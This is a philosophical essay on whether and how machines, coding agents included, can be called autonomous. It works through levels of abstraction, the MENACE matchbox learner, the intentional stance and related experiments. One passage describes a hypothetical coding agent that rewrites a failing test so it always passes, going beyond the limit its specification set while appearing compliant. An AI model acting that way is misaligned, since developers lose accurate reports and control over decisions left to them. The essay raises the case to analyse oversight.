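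The rating also depends on the task. Johnson and colleagues discuss the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition in which driverless vehicles had to navigate a course. A vehicle that was fully autonomous on the course might have been unable to fetch groceries. One that could follow a road but not deal with traffic was semi-autonomous in the competition, but would be fully autonomous if its task were to follow an empty road. Johnson and colleagues conclude that virtually any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task, and that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation.

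Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings support this. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is rated only A.3. It chooses its moves without oversight, but people have to start and end the games, deal with technical problems and make sure the tournament follows its rules. If the task were only to choose moves, AlphaGo would presumably be rated A.5.

Even for a fixed task, a higher level of autonomy does not always mean more influence. Johnson and colleagues doubt that a machine that only offers options is really at a lower level than one that chooses between them, if it filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are. Coding agents are often in this position. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, the most common reason for Claude Code to stop of its own accord, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had drawn up.

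When humans are involved also matters. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers and distinguished six forms of autonomy. One is operational autonomy, the absence of a human operator while the robot runs. Another, non-deterministic autonomy, concerns human involvement before it runs. Tollon, following Alterman's two stages, counts the work people do to prepare a machine against its autonomy in general, but in Kim, Anthis and Sebo's taxonomy that work does not affect operational autonomy.

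Researchers mostly seem to mean the operational form. Of the 235 papers that stated or implied a definition, 178 used it, and only 18 used the form concerned with what happens beforehand. Another 238 papers used "autonomous" as a label without indicating what it meant. This gives some support to Tollon's suspicion of the word, though Kim and colleagues assume that any meaning intended in those papers was the operational one.

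They also deny that human and machine involvement must add up to a fixed total. A remotely operated robot and a swarm of drones may both need a great deal of human involvement, but the robot does nothing without its operator, whereas the swarm pursues goals alongside one. Both score low on "independence from human control", so that measure misses the difference. The swarm has more of what Kim and colleagues call intentional autonomy, which is a machine's own goal-directed involvement.

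A level also does not specify under whose authority the machine acts. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* counts an agent as autonomous only if no principal retains authority over it. A principal has this authority if the agent acts under a mandate, an authorisation to act on the principal's behalf that the principal can revoke. Someone who can switch the agent off is not necessarily its principal, since a vendor may run an agent that acts for a customer. A driverless car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is therefore delegated rather than autonomous, however well it drives. The paper's example of an autonomous agent is one that learns a game by playing against itself.

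Under this definition, a machine can become autonomous without any change in the machine itself. If the developer's company ceases to exist, nobody inherits its authority over the coding agent, and the server keeps running, the agent will go on repairing tests exactly as before. But it will now be autonomous, because nobody has authority over it any longer.

But "widow" describes a relation and still refers to real people, and "autonomous" can refer to real machines in the same way if it too describes a relation. The objection shows that a level of autonomy is incomplete until someone specifies whom the machine is independent of, in which task, and under whose authority. A specification can include all of this, though the designer's view usually omits it.

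### How much independence users allow

A design permits a range of independence, and users decide how much of it an agent gets. Anthropic's February study concluded there was a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In practice, Claude Code almost never worked that long without stopping.

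Anthropic points out that the two are not directly comparable, because a task that takes a person five hours may take the model much less time. The growth in the longest stretches is better evidence. It was steady across model releases, which suggests that it also depended on users' trust and the jobs they chose. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

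Claude Code's independence also varies with who gives the instructions and how the user and Claude divide decisions, so a single autonomy rating would hide these differences. In Anthropic's June 2026 analysis, Claude typically took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. It took about 16 actions between prompts when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

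OpenAI and three universities studied the size of the jobs people hand over to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), 25.6% of sampled individual users had delegated at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated how long the jobs would take, and a large job can still involve close supervision. Codex users were also unusual, making up fewer than 1% of consumers active on either ChatGPT or Codex.

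Makers can also change the range. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they had chosen otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, though they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. On 14 August, Anthropic began switching most subscribers' new sessions to "auto mode", in which an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

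This is a very clear case of designed autonomy, because the change of default made Claude Code more independent of its users without requiring a new model. It is harder to tell how much more independent it became. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and approve without thinking, and some of the people behind the 97% had probably done so already. For them, the specification changed more than the practice did. Claude Code also became subject to a second program, so it gained more independence from human control than from control in general.

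### What a specification can make true

People can give a machine autonomy, in the sense of permission to act, by writing a rule that grants it. If a team's rules let a coding agent edit any file in a folder without asking, the agent has permission to do so, just as a licence makes someone a licensed driver. The SAE levels of driving automation are similar, because the manufacturer's intention determines which level applies.

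A specification cannot, however, make an agent self-sufficient. If a team labeled an agent "A.4" when it gives up at the first error message, the agent would be permitted to do work that it cannot do. A specification also can't ensure that people pay attention. It can require the developer to approve deletions, but she may not read the requests.

Specifying an agent's limits also cannot guarantee that the agent will respect them. Suppose a specification puts the coding agent at A.3 by requiring it to ask before it deletes a test. When the agent cannot get the program to pass a test, it rewrites the test to pass whatever the program does. This follows the letter of the rule, but the agent has made the decision that the rule was supposed to leave to the developer. The specification still puts the agent at A.3, although the agent's conduct was closer to A.4. Someone has to look at what the agent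 did to find this out, and the answer may depend on how closely they look. A developer who sees only that all the tests passed would have no reason to think that the agent had exceeded its level.

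## How the level of description decides whether a system counts as autonomous

A developer and a colleague may disagree about how independently a coding agent worked overnight if the developer sees only that all the tests passed and the colleague reads every edit. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued that many such disagreements arise because people describe a thing by different features without saying which. On their account, whether something is an agent depends on the features chosen to describe it, and under suitable descriptions some computer programs are agents, and even moral agents, without free will or mental states. If they are right, Tollon's levels of design and description are two choices of features, and we can check whether a system counts as autonomous at each.

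### Observables and levels

The method starts from observables. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines an observable as a typed variable together with a statement of which feature of a system it represents. A typed variable is a name with a set of possible values, such as *colour* with the values red, amber and green. This variable could represent the colour a traffic light in Rome is showing. Oxford's lights need a different observable because they also show red and amber together.

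A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. To describe a system at a level, one also states which combinations of their values can occur. Four Roman traffic lights at a crossing have 81 conceivable combinations of colours, but a description of a working crossing excludes the one in which all four are green.

Floridi's *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* illustrates the choice of level with wine. A taster records acidity, colour and fruit, while a buyer records the maker, vintage and price and would get little use from the taster's list. One level can also refine another. Someone building a traffic light needs wavelengths instead of colour names, and each name corresponds to a band of wavelengths. The two descriptions have to agree, so a light that is red at the coarse level must have a wavelength in the red band at the finer one.

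Floridi concedes that reality probably does not come in layers, and defends only levels of observation. If Tollon means a level in Floridi's sense, then "the level of design" is a list of features that someone decided to record, not a deep layer of the machine where autonomy is missing.

### Three criteria and a two-state machine

Floridi and Sanders treat anything that changes as a set of states with rules for moving between them. They call a change of state external if it involves input from the environment or output to it, and internal otherwise. Something is an agent at a given level if it meets three criteria there:

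- Interactivity: it can respond to a stimulus by changing state.
- Autonomy: it can change state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

An observer of a robot vacuum cleaner records whether it is docked or cleaning and whether anybody presses its button. The function δ(*s*, *i*) gives the state that follows state *s* when the input is *i*. The robot is interactive because a press makes it leave the dock and start cleaning (δ(docked, press) = cleaning), whereas without a press it stays docked. It is also autonomous because after a while it returns to the dock without a press (δ(cleaning, none) = docked). It isn't adaptable, since δ is the same every day. If it ran out of power on a thick new rug and from then on returned to its dock earlier, an observer with a clock would have to replace δ with a new rule, and the robot would count as adaptable.

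Now suppose the owner has been sending the robot home using a phone upstairs. A second observer, who also records commands from the phone, classifies one of the changes differently.

| Change of state | Observer on the sofa | Observer who also records the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Docked to cleaning | Follows a button press (external) | Follows a button press (external) |
| Cleaning to docked | Follows no input (internal) | Follows a command (external) |

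The second observer finds no internal changes, so at that level the robot is not autonomous. Describing a system in more detail may change whether it counts as autonomous, though not whether it counts as red, because autonomy depends on the absence of a stimulus. An observer can establish only that no stimulus appeared among the things recorded, and recording more things may reveal one.

The criteria are also easy to meet. *The Ethics of Information* (Floridi, 2013) applies them to objects as a video camera would show them over 30 seconds. A rock meets none of the three criteria and a person meets all of them. A pendulum is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. A thermostat is not autonomous, although Tollon used it as an example of something that changes state by itself. The pendulum's classification also changes if we add observables. According to Floridi and Sanders, it becomes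 adaptable once the description includes air resistance, and interactive once it includes the whistling sound it makes in the air.

Floridi and Sanders's definition of autonomy is much weaker than the engineering one. It includes no condition about people, so a machine that someone steers all day could meet it by changing state between commands. A pendulum also meets it, without doing any task.

### A machine made of matchboxes

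Floridi and Sanders's best example of a system whose status depends on the level is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. The AI researcher Donald Michie built it in the early 1960s to show how a mechanism could learn noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). It has one matchbox for each position it can face as the opening player, not counting rotations and reflections. Michie (1963) put the number at 287, though Floridi gives 304. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a legal move. A game goes as follows:

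1. The operator finds the box for the current position, starting with the empty board, and draws a bead at random. Its colour determines MENACE's move.
2. The opponent moves, and the operator goes to the box for the new position. MENACE makes at most five moves in a game.
3. If MENACE loses, the operator removes the bead that was drawn from each box used.
4. If the game is a draw, each of those beads goes back with one more of the same colour. If MENACE wins, each goes back with three more.

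The empty board has three essentially different openings: the centre, a corner and an edge. Suppose the first box starts with four beads for each. The chance of opening in the centre is then 4 in 12, or 33%. If MENACE opens there and wins, the box will have seven centre beads out of 15, and the chance rises to 47%. If it opens there and loses, the chance falls to 3 in 11, or 27%. According to Floridi, losing moves become impossible after enough games.

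He describes the machine at three levels and gives these verdicts:

| Level | What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The board after each move, and the result | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tournament | A series of games and their results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System | The games, plus the boxes, beads and rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |

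Someone who watches one game cannot tell whether MENACE learns. Over a tournament, statistics reveal that it chooses differently in positions it has met before, so its rule seems to change. Once the boxes are open, the observer can see that the rule was always the same. If *b*(*m*) is the number of beads for move *m* in the current box, and *B* is the total number of beads in that box, the probability of choosing *m* is

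*P*(*m*) = *b*(*m*) / *B*

in the first game and in the thousandth. The bead counts change, but at this level they belong to the machine's state, so a change in them is a change of state and not of rule.

MENACE therefore loses its adaptability because the observer now counts the beads as part of its state instead of its rules. Floridi does not seem entirely settled on this. When he defines adaptability, he remarks that it may follow from the other two criteria if a system stores its rules in a part of its state that the observer can see. MENACE with its boxes open looks like such a system, yet he counts it as not adaptable. The two remarks are consistent if "rule" means the current odds in the first and the formula that produces them in the second, but then we have to decide which one to call the rule before we can apply the criterion.

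The autonomy column matters most for Tollon's thesis, and its entry is "yes" at every level. The system level is the designer's view of MENACE, since it includes everything inside the machine as well as its operating manual. If "autonomy" could not refer to anything at that level, Floridi's verdict there would make no sense. Anyone who cites MENACE to show that a machine's autonomy disappears when we look inside it is confusing autonomy with another property.

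There are other reasons to doubt the verdict that MENACE is autonomous. Apart from an opening move on an empty board, each of its moves follows one by the opponent. Floridi adds that its choices appear nondeterministic to someone watching a single game, and he seems to treat this as support for their autonomy. But moves can also look unpredictable because the observer has a poor view. He and Sanders describe a spectator who sees a chessboard only edge-on, so that each column of squares merges into one. To this spectator, captures seem to happen at random and chess looks like "an almost random game", though the players choose every move. MENACE also needs an operator to open its matchboxes, and at a level of description that included the operator's hand, it would do nothing until the operator drew a bead.

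### The user's view and the designer's view

Floridi and Sanders use the criteria to argue that an artificial system can be a moral agent. They imagine a security camera that records two carers, H and W, in a hospital. Both respond to a patient, make their own decisions and revise their methods as they learn. H kills the patient and W cures her. One carer is human and the other is artificial, but a viewer cannot tell from the recording which is human. Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil, and conclude that both carers are moral agents.

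Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, reply that the camera gives only the user's view. The designer also sees the table that controls the machine, which lists, for each state and input, what the machine will do and which state it will enter next. Grodzinsky et al. distinguish tables that the machine cannot modify, can modify, and can modify fully. A system with a fully modifiable table could presumably rewrite any entry, including those that govern how it rewrites the others.

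A machine with an unmodifiable table might pass for a human carer on camera, but the two differ from the designer's view, because the machine can only look up the next entry. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that the machine is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. This is plausible if someone wrote the table line by line. If the entry for a certain pulse and temperature is a fatal dose, whoever wrote that entry decided on the dose, even if the patient arrives years later.

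They also ask whether a system that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible. In the case most favourable to the machine, they grant it a fully modifiable table, along with "learning*" and "intentionality*", where the asterisks mark machine counterparts of the human capacities. They argue that even if it then met Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, the designer would keep strong moral responsibility. There is good reason to agree, because somebody gave the machine its first table and the ability to rewrite it, then put it to work without knowing what it would become. If whoever did this is to blame for taking the risk, the case is not a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human seems to meet the conditions for blame.

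The two sides agree more here than they seem to, because Floridi also thinks that engineers remain responsible for what they design. He compares engineers with the parents of a serial killer in his thirties. People may bitterly blame the parents for how their son turned out, but will not send them to prison. Floridi calls the parents responsible and the son accountable, and holds that machines can be accountable in this sense. A designer's responsibility therefore does not settle whether the machine is an agent or whether it is autonomous.

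### Trained networks

The designer of a machine that works from a phrase book has every entry and can find out what the machine will do by reading them. The makers of a trained network also have all of its parameters, but they can't learn its behavior that way.

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its weights, the numbers that determine this computation, usually stay fixed while it runs. In principle, one could write out the whole model as an unchangeable table with a row for each possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, texts of just ten tokens would need 10⁵⁰ rows, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. The model's makers have a compressed version of this table and can compute any row by running the model. But they can't work out its behaviour by reading the weights, as the author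 of a phrase book could by reading the page.

Under Grodzinsky and colleagues' classification, such a model seems not to be a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for it. But the designer can't be responsible for the same reason as with the phrase book, because nobody wrote the model's entries. The same is true of MENACE. If its operator stopped adding and removing beads after a thousand games, its table would be fixed, yet no one would have chosen to have 41 green beads in a certain box. Whether a machine can alter its table and whether a person decided what the table contains are separate questions. The makers of a network may still be fully responsible for it, but because they chose the training and released the result.

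Even the people who wrote a program may be unable to explain its behavior in useful terms. Floridi's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He reports that its programmers could not explain how it played in the language of chess.

The overnight coding agent also tests the distinction between modifiable and unmodifiable tables. When a repair fails, the agent stops trying that approach, so a developer reading its log may think that its rules have changed. Its makers would point out that its weights haven't changed and only the text it is working from has grown. The disagreement about MENACE is the same, except that it concerns beads instead of text. If the agent also keeps a file of lessons that it reads at the start of each job, it can modify its table if the file counts as part of the table, but not if the file counts as input. Grodzinsky and colleagues'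 categories therefore also depend on a choice of description, and inspecting the inside of the machine does not settle that choice.

### Human beings under the same treatment

Floridi argues that a machine should not be disqualified as an agent because, at some level of description, we could ascribe its behaviour to its designer. By that standard, people might also fail to count as agents under a sufficiently detailed description. He warns that neuroscience may one day force us to conclude that there are no moral agents at all.

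Suppose scientists could record every connection in a surgeon's brain and knew the fixed laws by which those connections strengthen and weaken. After a botched operation, she changes her technique. Her colleagues would say that she now follows a different rule. The scientists would say that some connections have changed according to the same laws as before, as someone might say of MENACE with its boxes open. At the scientists' level of description she is not adaptable, so she does not meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria for an agent. Since few people would deny that she has ever learned anything, it is more sensible to conclude that this level is a bad one for finding out whether somebody learns.

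The surgeon would still be autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's weak sense, because a brain goes on changing state in a dark and silent room, and finer measurements would only reveal more of these changes. But the verdict could change if we drew the system's boundary elsewhere. If the system were one small region of her brain, signals from neighbouring regions would count as stimuli, and many changes that were internal to the surgeon would be external to the region. Moving the boundary can also increase the number of agents. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that the tentacles of an octopus meet all three criteria, and denies that existing AI systems are agents comparable to human beings or other organisms. If a tentacle can meet the criteria, the fact that a machine meets them shows rather little about the machine.

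Grodzinsky and colleagues could reply that somebody designed the machine, whereas nobody designed the surgeon's brain. That is true, but this difference concerns how each came to exist, which is design in the sense of making. Even a complete description of how each works now would not include it.

### Choosing a level for a purpose

No single level shows things as they really are. Floridi calls the levels at which MENACE is and is not an agent "equally natural", so naturalness cannot decide between them. He also does not favour the most detailed level, which would be useless to the wine buyer. Floridi and Sanders tie the choice of level to purpose, since people model a system for some purpose and can judge the model by how well it serves that purpose. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* they deny that stating one's level is enough to make any model acceptable. Models can still be compared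 by how informative and coherent they are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data.

These standards rule out bad models, but they may leave several good ones that conflict. Floridi, for example, thinks that a level of description that hides the code is appropriate for commercial software whose users cannot read it, and that a program that learns may be an agent at that level. For open-source software he prefers a level that includes the code, at which the same program would merely be following rules. A company could then end its program's agency by publishing the code unchanged. Floridi can answer that the program was only ever an agent at a level, so nothing about the program has changed. But then its agency reflects the customer's access to the code as much as the program itself, which is a strange basis for deciding who or what is a moral agent.

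Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, object that some levels of description are dangerous out of context because they obscure the humans who are part of a computer system. They want descriptions to connect computer systems to the people who create and deploy them, at least when agency and responsibility are at issue. This is reasonable for questions about blame, but it would be too strong as a general rule, because an engineer looking for a fault in a circuit doesn't need to know who manufactured it.

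For engineering autonomy, the objection can serve as a test of whether a level of description suits the question. To find out whether a machine works without ongoing human control, we need an observable for human control. The observer on the sofa had no observable for the phone, and so was wrong about the robot even though every entry in the record was correct. The second observer's level was better because it included a channel through which somebody might have been directing the robot, and it would have been better even if the phone had sent nothing.

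Whether a coding agent can be called autonomous also depends on whether the description covers what people did. A list of tests that failed yesterday and pass today can't establish that the agent worked alone, since a contractor might have been approving its commands. A full log of commands and approvals would settle the question, whether a user or a designer read it. A list of the agent's weights would not, because it contains nothing that "autonomous" could refer to. The word could be used again if the makers added a record of human input. Many makers presumably keep such a record already, since they need to know when people interrupt their agents.

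Purpose is therefore enough to choose a level for a question as definite as "Did anyone direct the agent between dusk and dawn?" It helps less with "Is the agent a moral agent?", because the parties disagree about what that question is for. Floridi wants to trace good and evil to their sources, including sources that no one can sensibly blame, so he has reason to ignore what happens inside H and W. Grodzinsky and colleagues want designers to take responsibility for what they build, so they have reason to examine the machine's internal workings. Deciding which purpose should determine what "moral" means would require an argument about morality.

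## Whether a description of a machine as autonomous can be true

People often describe machines in ways that feel natural but aren't true. A driver whose car won't start on cold mornings may say that it hates the winter. If autonomy belongs to our descriptions of machines, as Tollon suggests, we need to know whether calling a coding agent autonomous is like this remark or is a factual report, like reading the car's fuel gauge. The description might also help us predict what the agent will do without being strictly true.

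### McCarthy's thermostat and Dennett's stance

The computer scientist John McCarthy raised the same question about beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that even a thermostat can be said to have them. It needs only three beliefs, which are that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. Anyone who knows which one the thermostat currently has can predict whether the heating will come on.

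McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. We can easily check the beliefs ascribed to a thermostat because we know how thermostats work, but for the same reason we learn little from ascribing them. McCarthy thought ascription was most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

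He also thought it could help someone who had the complete listing of a program. The listing does not show the program's state at a given moment. A simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and any finite number of simulations may be too few to establish a general statement about what the program does. A programmer can also trace a fault to a false belief and then read only the code that produced it. Someone debugging a coding agent reasons this way when she concludes that the agent "thought" it was testing the new version of a file but was testing the old one.

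The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already taken a similar view in his 1971 essay "Intentional Systems", which distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we rely on what it is designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Design here means specification, since we need not open the clock to make the prediction. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. People usually take this stance when they play against a chess program. Shoham (1993) says in *Agent-oriented programming* that the issue for Dennett is whether we can coherently view a system as having intentions, not whether it really has them.

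*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best available way to explain how language models behave, and that researchers already use its vocabulary in their experiments. Language models fit McCarthy's view of when ascription is most useful, because even a model's makers cannot work out its behaviour from its weights.

In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Dennett argued that the patterns we find from the intentional stance are real, although his theory can make beliefs sound like convenient fictions. On his account, data contain a pattern if some description of them is more efficient than listing every item. A few words can describe a row of a thousand dots that alternate between black and white, but a random row has to be listed dot by dot. The alternation is there whether or not anybody notices it. Similarly, "it is trying to get the tests to pass" summarises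 thousands of commands from a coding agent and helps to predict the next one. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact that makes one of them right.

### Why calling a light switch an agent is too cheap

The obvious objection is that everything qualifies as autonomous. Shoham gives the example of a light switch, which we could treat as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so exactly when it believes we want it to. We flick the switch to tell it what we want. This description is coherent, and predictions based on it are never wrong.

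Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, add the example of a rock, which we could credit with the goal of rolling down a hill or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite a mathematical result from inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers observe behaviour and infer a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that the behaviour would maximise. Suppose the rule scores every outcome as zero. Then any course of behaviour earns

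0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0,

and no alternative earns more, so every course of behaviour is optimal. At least one reward function therefore fits anything a system does. Behaviour alone cannot tell us which goal a system has, or whether it has a goal in any interesting sense.

Shoham answers that the story about the light switch "does not buy us anything", because a simpler mechanical description works as well. He accepts a mental term only if there is a precise theory of what it means, the relevant part of the machine conforms to that theory, and the theory makes a real contribution to analysing or designing the machine. If the labels were arbitrary, engineers could swap "belief" and "commitment", or call them "F112" and "F358", and lose nothing.

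He gives "know" as an example of a term that meets these conditions. Engineers working on computer networks used to reason that processor B would not send its next message because it knew that processor A did not yet know the network was working again. Researchers made this reasoning exact with a logic of knowledge borrowed from philosophy, then used that logic to prove how the network would behave. In principle, they could have replaced every mention of knowledge with a statement about the states of the processors, but the statements would have become complicated and the researchers would have lost the intuition that guided them.

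The coding agent also passes this kind of test. If we say that it is trying to repair the tests, we can predict that it will try another repair when the first one fails. We could not predict this from a list of the commands it has run. Talk of goals adds nothing for a script that reruns the tests at midnight, since that description already covers everything the script does.

But how useful a description is depends on who uses it. Shoham observes that people have stopped explaining things as if they were alive as they have learned more, both in the history of science and in childhood. A being that could calculate everything happening in the agent's chips would not need to mention goals. If usefulness alone made a description true, it would be true for us that the agent has goals, but not for this being. Dennett's claim about patterns avoids that result, because the shorter description, which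 mentions goals, would still fit the agent's behaviour even if the being had no use for it.

McCarthy thought that some concepts have a definite meaning only within an approximate theory. Suppose one ski instructor says that a student fell because he didn't bend his knees, and another blames the way he distributed his weight. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first was right. They can settle the matter because they share a rough theory of skiing, without having to define a bent knee in terms of atoms. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* applies this to deliberate action, a useful concept that "may seem to vanish if examined too closely". In the same way, "autonomous" may not appear in a description of a model's weights, but a coarser description that uses the word can still be true or false.

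### What good predictions leave open

Attributing goals to a machine can help people predict what it will do without showing that it is autonomous. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a chess-playing machine, later known as the Turk, which had a human player hidden in its cabinet. Spectators who assumed that the machine wanted to win would have predicted its moves fairly well, because the hidden player had that goal, but they would have been wrong to think the machine was playing by itself. Similarly, a drone flown by radio can look just as purposeful as one that flies itself.

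Dennett's intentional stance helps us find purposeful behaviour, but it can't show whether a machine is autonomous in the engineering sense. That depends on where the control comes from, and a program or a person hidden inside the machine can produce the same behaviour.

The fact that people find such descriptions natural does not prove much either. Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that studies of whether people take the intentional stance towards robots have tended to examine only whether people attribute mental states to them. These studies neglect whether people also treat the robots as rational, which is part of Dennett's stance. A volunteer may say that a robot "wants" the red block without expecting it to do whatever would get it the block.

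### Fortified ascription

If good predictions are not enough, we could look at what produces the behaviour. Rohde and Stewart propose this in *Ascriptional and 'genuine' autonomy* (2008), but their starting point makes it hard to say what looking would achieve. They distinguish an observer's judgement that something is autonomous from the fact that it is, then ask whether this distinction holds if, as the biologist Humberto Maturana put it, "everything said is said by an observer".

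They illustrate the dictum with a story by Maturana and his colleague Francisco Varela. A pilot who has never left his submarine steers it skilfully through a reef by watching the meters and pulling levers according to their readings. Someone on the shore would say that he is avoiding obstacles. The pilot does not know what an obstacle, a reef or even a submarine is, and would describe the journey in terms of meters and levers. Maturana and Varela meant the story to be about biology, where the organism's point of view differs from the biologist's.

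In *Ascriptional and 'genuine' autonomy*, Rohde and Stewart argue that science is not about objects that exist independently of any observer, because scientists are themselves observers with their own concepts. If that is right, nobody can check the judgement that a machine is autonomous against a fact that is independent of observers. Rohde and Stewart therefore deny that the distinction between ascribed and genuine autonomy can hold in its strict sense, but they keep a looser version because it has often been useful.

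The looser version is "fortified ascription". Rohde and Stewart argue that we can improve on a first impression by forming a serious hypothesis about the mechanism that generates the behaviour and investigating it. This goes against the spirit of both Dennett's stance and the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. The result is still an observer's judgement, but one based on knowledge of the mechanism. A spectator who thinks the Turk plays by itself is making a mere ascription, which he could test by opening the cabinet.

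Computer models can show that a mechanism would work. Rohde and Stewart cite Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation of the Baldwin effect, in which what animals learn during their lives influences how their species evolves. Some biologists had suspected that this was a disguised form of Lamarck's idea that offspring inherit what their parents learned. According to Rohde and Stewart, the simulation removed that suspicion by showing how the effect could arise.

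Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, objects that describing a mechanism does not show that the description matches the world. He thinks such descriptions once gave artificial intelligence and some of cognitive psychology a "veneer of objectivity", and that they will persuade supporters more than sceptics. He is right about mechanisms that nobody has tested. A program that could have produced the Turk's moves does not show that the Turk had no man inside. But we can test such descriptions, and for machines this is often easy. An engineer who suspects that someone is steering an agent from outside can cut its network connection and see whether it carries on.

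The story of the submarine also supports less than Rohde and Stewart take from it. A reef can sink the submarine even if the pilot has no concept of a reef. The person on the shore who says that the submarine is passing through a reef is right, and would be wrong if it were in open water. So a description can be true even though its terms play no part in how the system works. Likewise, it can be true that nobody controlled a coding agent last night even if the agent has no concept of human control. Everything said is said by an observer, but what an observer says can still be right or wrong, as a tide table can.

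Cummins gives a better warning about observers when he says not to confuse the domain in which a system operates with the domain in which we describe it. His example is a simplified bacterium swimming towards sugar. It has one sensor, two ways of moving, and a chance of switching between them that depends on whether the sugar concentration is rising. He writes that, viewed as a mechanism, the bacterium is indistinguishable from a designed machine, and nothing in the mechanism justifies calling it an agent. We call it one because we know that swimming towards sugar keeps the cell alive.

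No part of this mechanism is a purpose, but the swimming still helps to keep the cell alive. Similarly, finding nothing called autonomy in a coding agent's weights does not show that the agent was under somebody's control.

Cummins thinks that autonomy is less troublesome than agency in this respect. By autonomy he means roughly the constitutive kind, an organisation that keeps itself going, and he is willing to ascribe it to tornadoes and flames. He argues that we can do so "in a disinterested fashion", although our verdict may change with the timescale or detail of our observations. When we call something an agent, however, we also treat some things as good or bad for it, and so slightly take its side. Engineering autonomy seems to be something we can ascribe disinterestedly, since we don't have to care how things go for a machine to report that nobody was steering it.

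### The perceptual crossing experiment

Rohde and Stewart illustrate their proposal with an experiment by Malika Auvray and colleagues at the University of Compiègne, which tested how people recognise another person from almost no information. Lenay and Stewart describe it in detail in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (2012). Ten pairs of people took part, blindfolded and in separate rooms. Each person used a mouse to move along a 600-pixel line whose ends joined to make a circle. Whenever they touched something, a pin pressed against a finger of their other hand, with the same pressure whatever they had touched.

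Each participant could meet three things, all four pixels wide:

- The partner, at the position the partner was currently exploring. When the two met, both felt the pin.
- A fixed lure, which never moved.
- A moving lure, attached to the partner at a distance of 50 pixels. It copied the partner's every movement, but the partner felt nothing when someone touched it.

The experimenters asked the participants to click whenever they thought they had met their partner, without explaining how the moving lure worked. The moving lure made exactly the same movements as the partner, so nobody could tell the two apart from their movements alone. These are the results, with each click assigned to whatever the participant had touched in the two seconds before it:

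| What the participant touched | Share of contacts | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Moving lure | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed lure | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

Participants could not recognise their partners. After a contact, they were at least as likely to click on the moving lure as on the partner (last column). About two-thirds of their clicks were correct because they touched the partner more than three times as often as the moving lure.

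Lenay and Stewart explain this by how people explore. When participants felt something, they tended to reverse direction and go back over it. If two partners met, both felt the contact and turned back, so they kept meeting. If one met the moving lure, the other felt nothing and wandered off, taking the lure along. Together, the two people solved a problem that neither could solve alone.

This bears on the dispute in two ways. First, the partner and the lure really did differ in whether they responded to being touched, although no observer could have found this difference without interacting with them, just by watching how they moved. Second, if we know the mechanism, we know when to distrust the judgement. If the partner is hovering around some object 50 pixels away, the lure will hover around the participant, who will probably click on it. We could not have learned that from a success rate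 of 66%, so here an explanation improves on an ascription.

The experiment does not show that whatever people recognise in this way is a mind. A short program that turned back after every contact would presumably also keep meeting the participant, who would then click on it. We would know that the click was a mistake only if we knew what the participant had met.

In a second experiment, each kind of object made its own sound, and 20 participants had to work out which sound belonged to their partner. They were right 77.5% of the time over four sessions and 85% in the last. So individuals could learn to use a difference that had previously helped them only as a pair. A later study with similar equipment, *The Feeling Is Mutual*, found that people perceived their partner more clearly when the two recognised each other, but not when only one recognised the other.

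### The right kinds of goals

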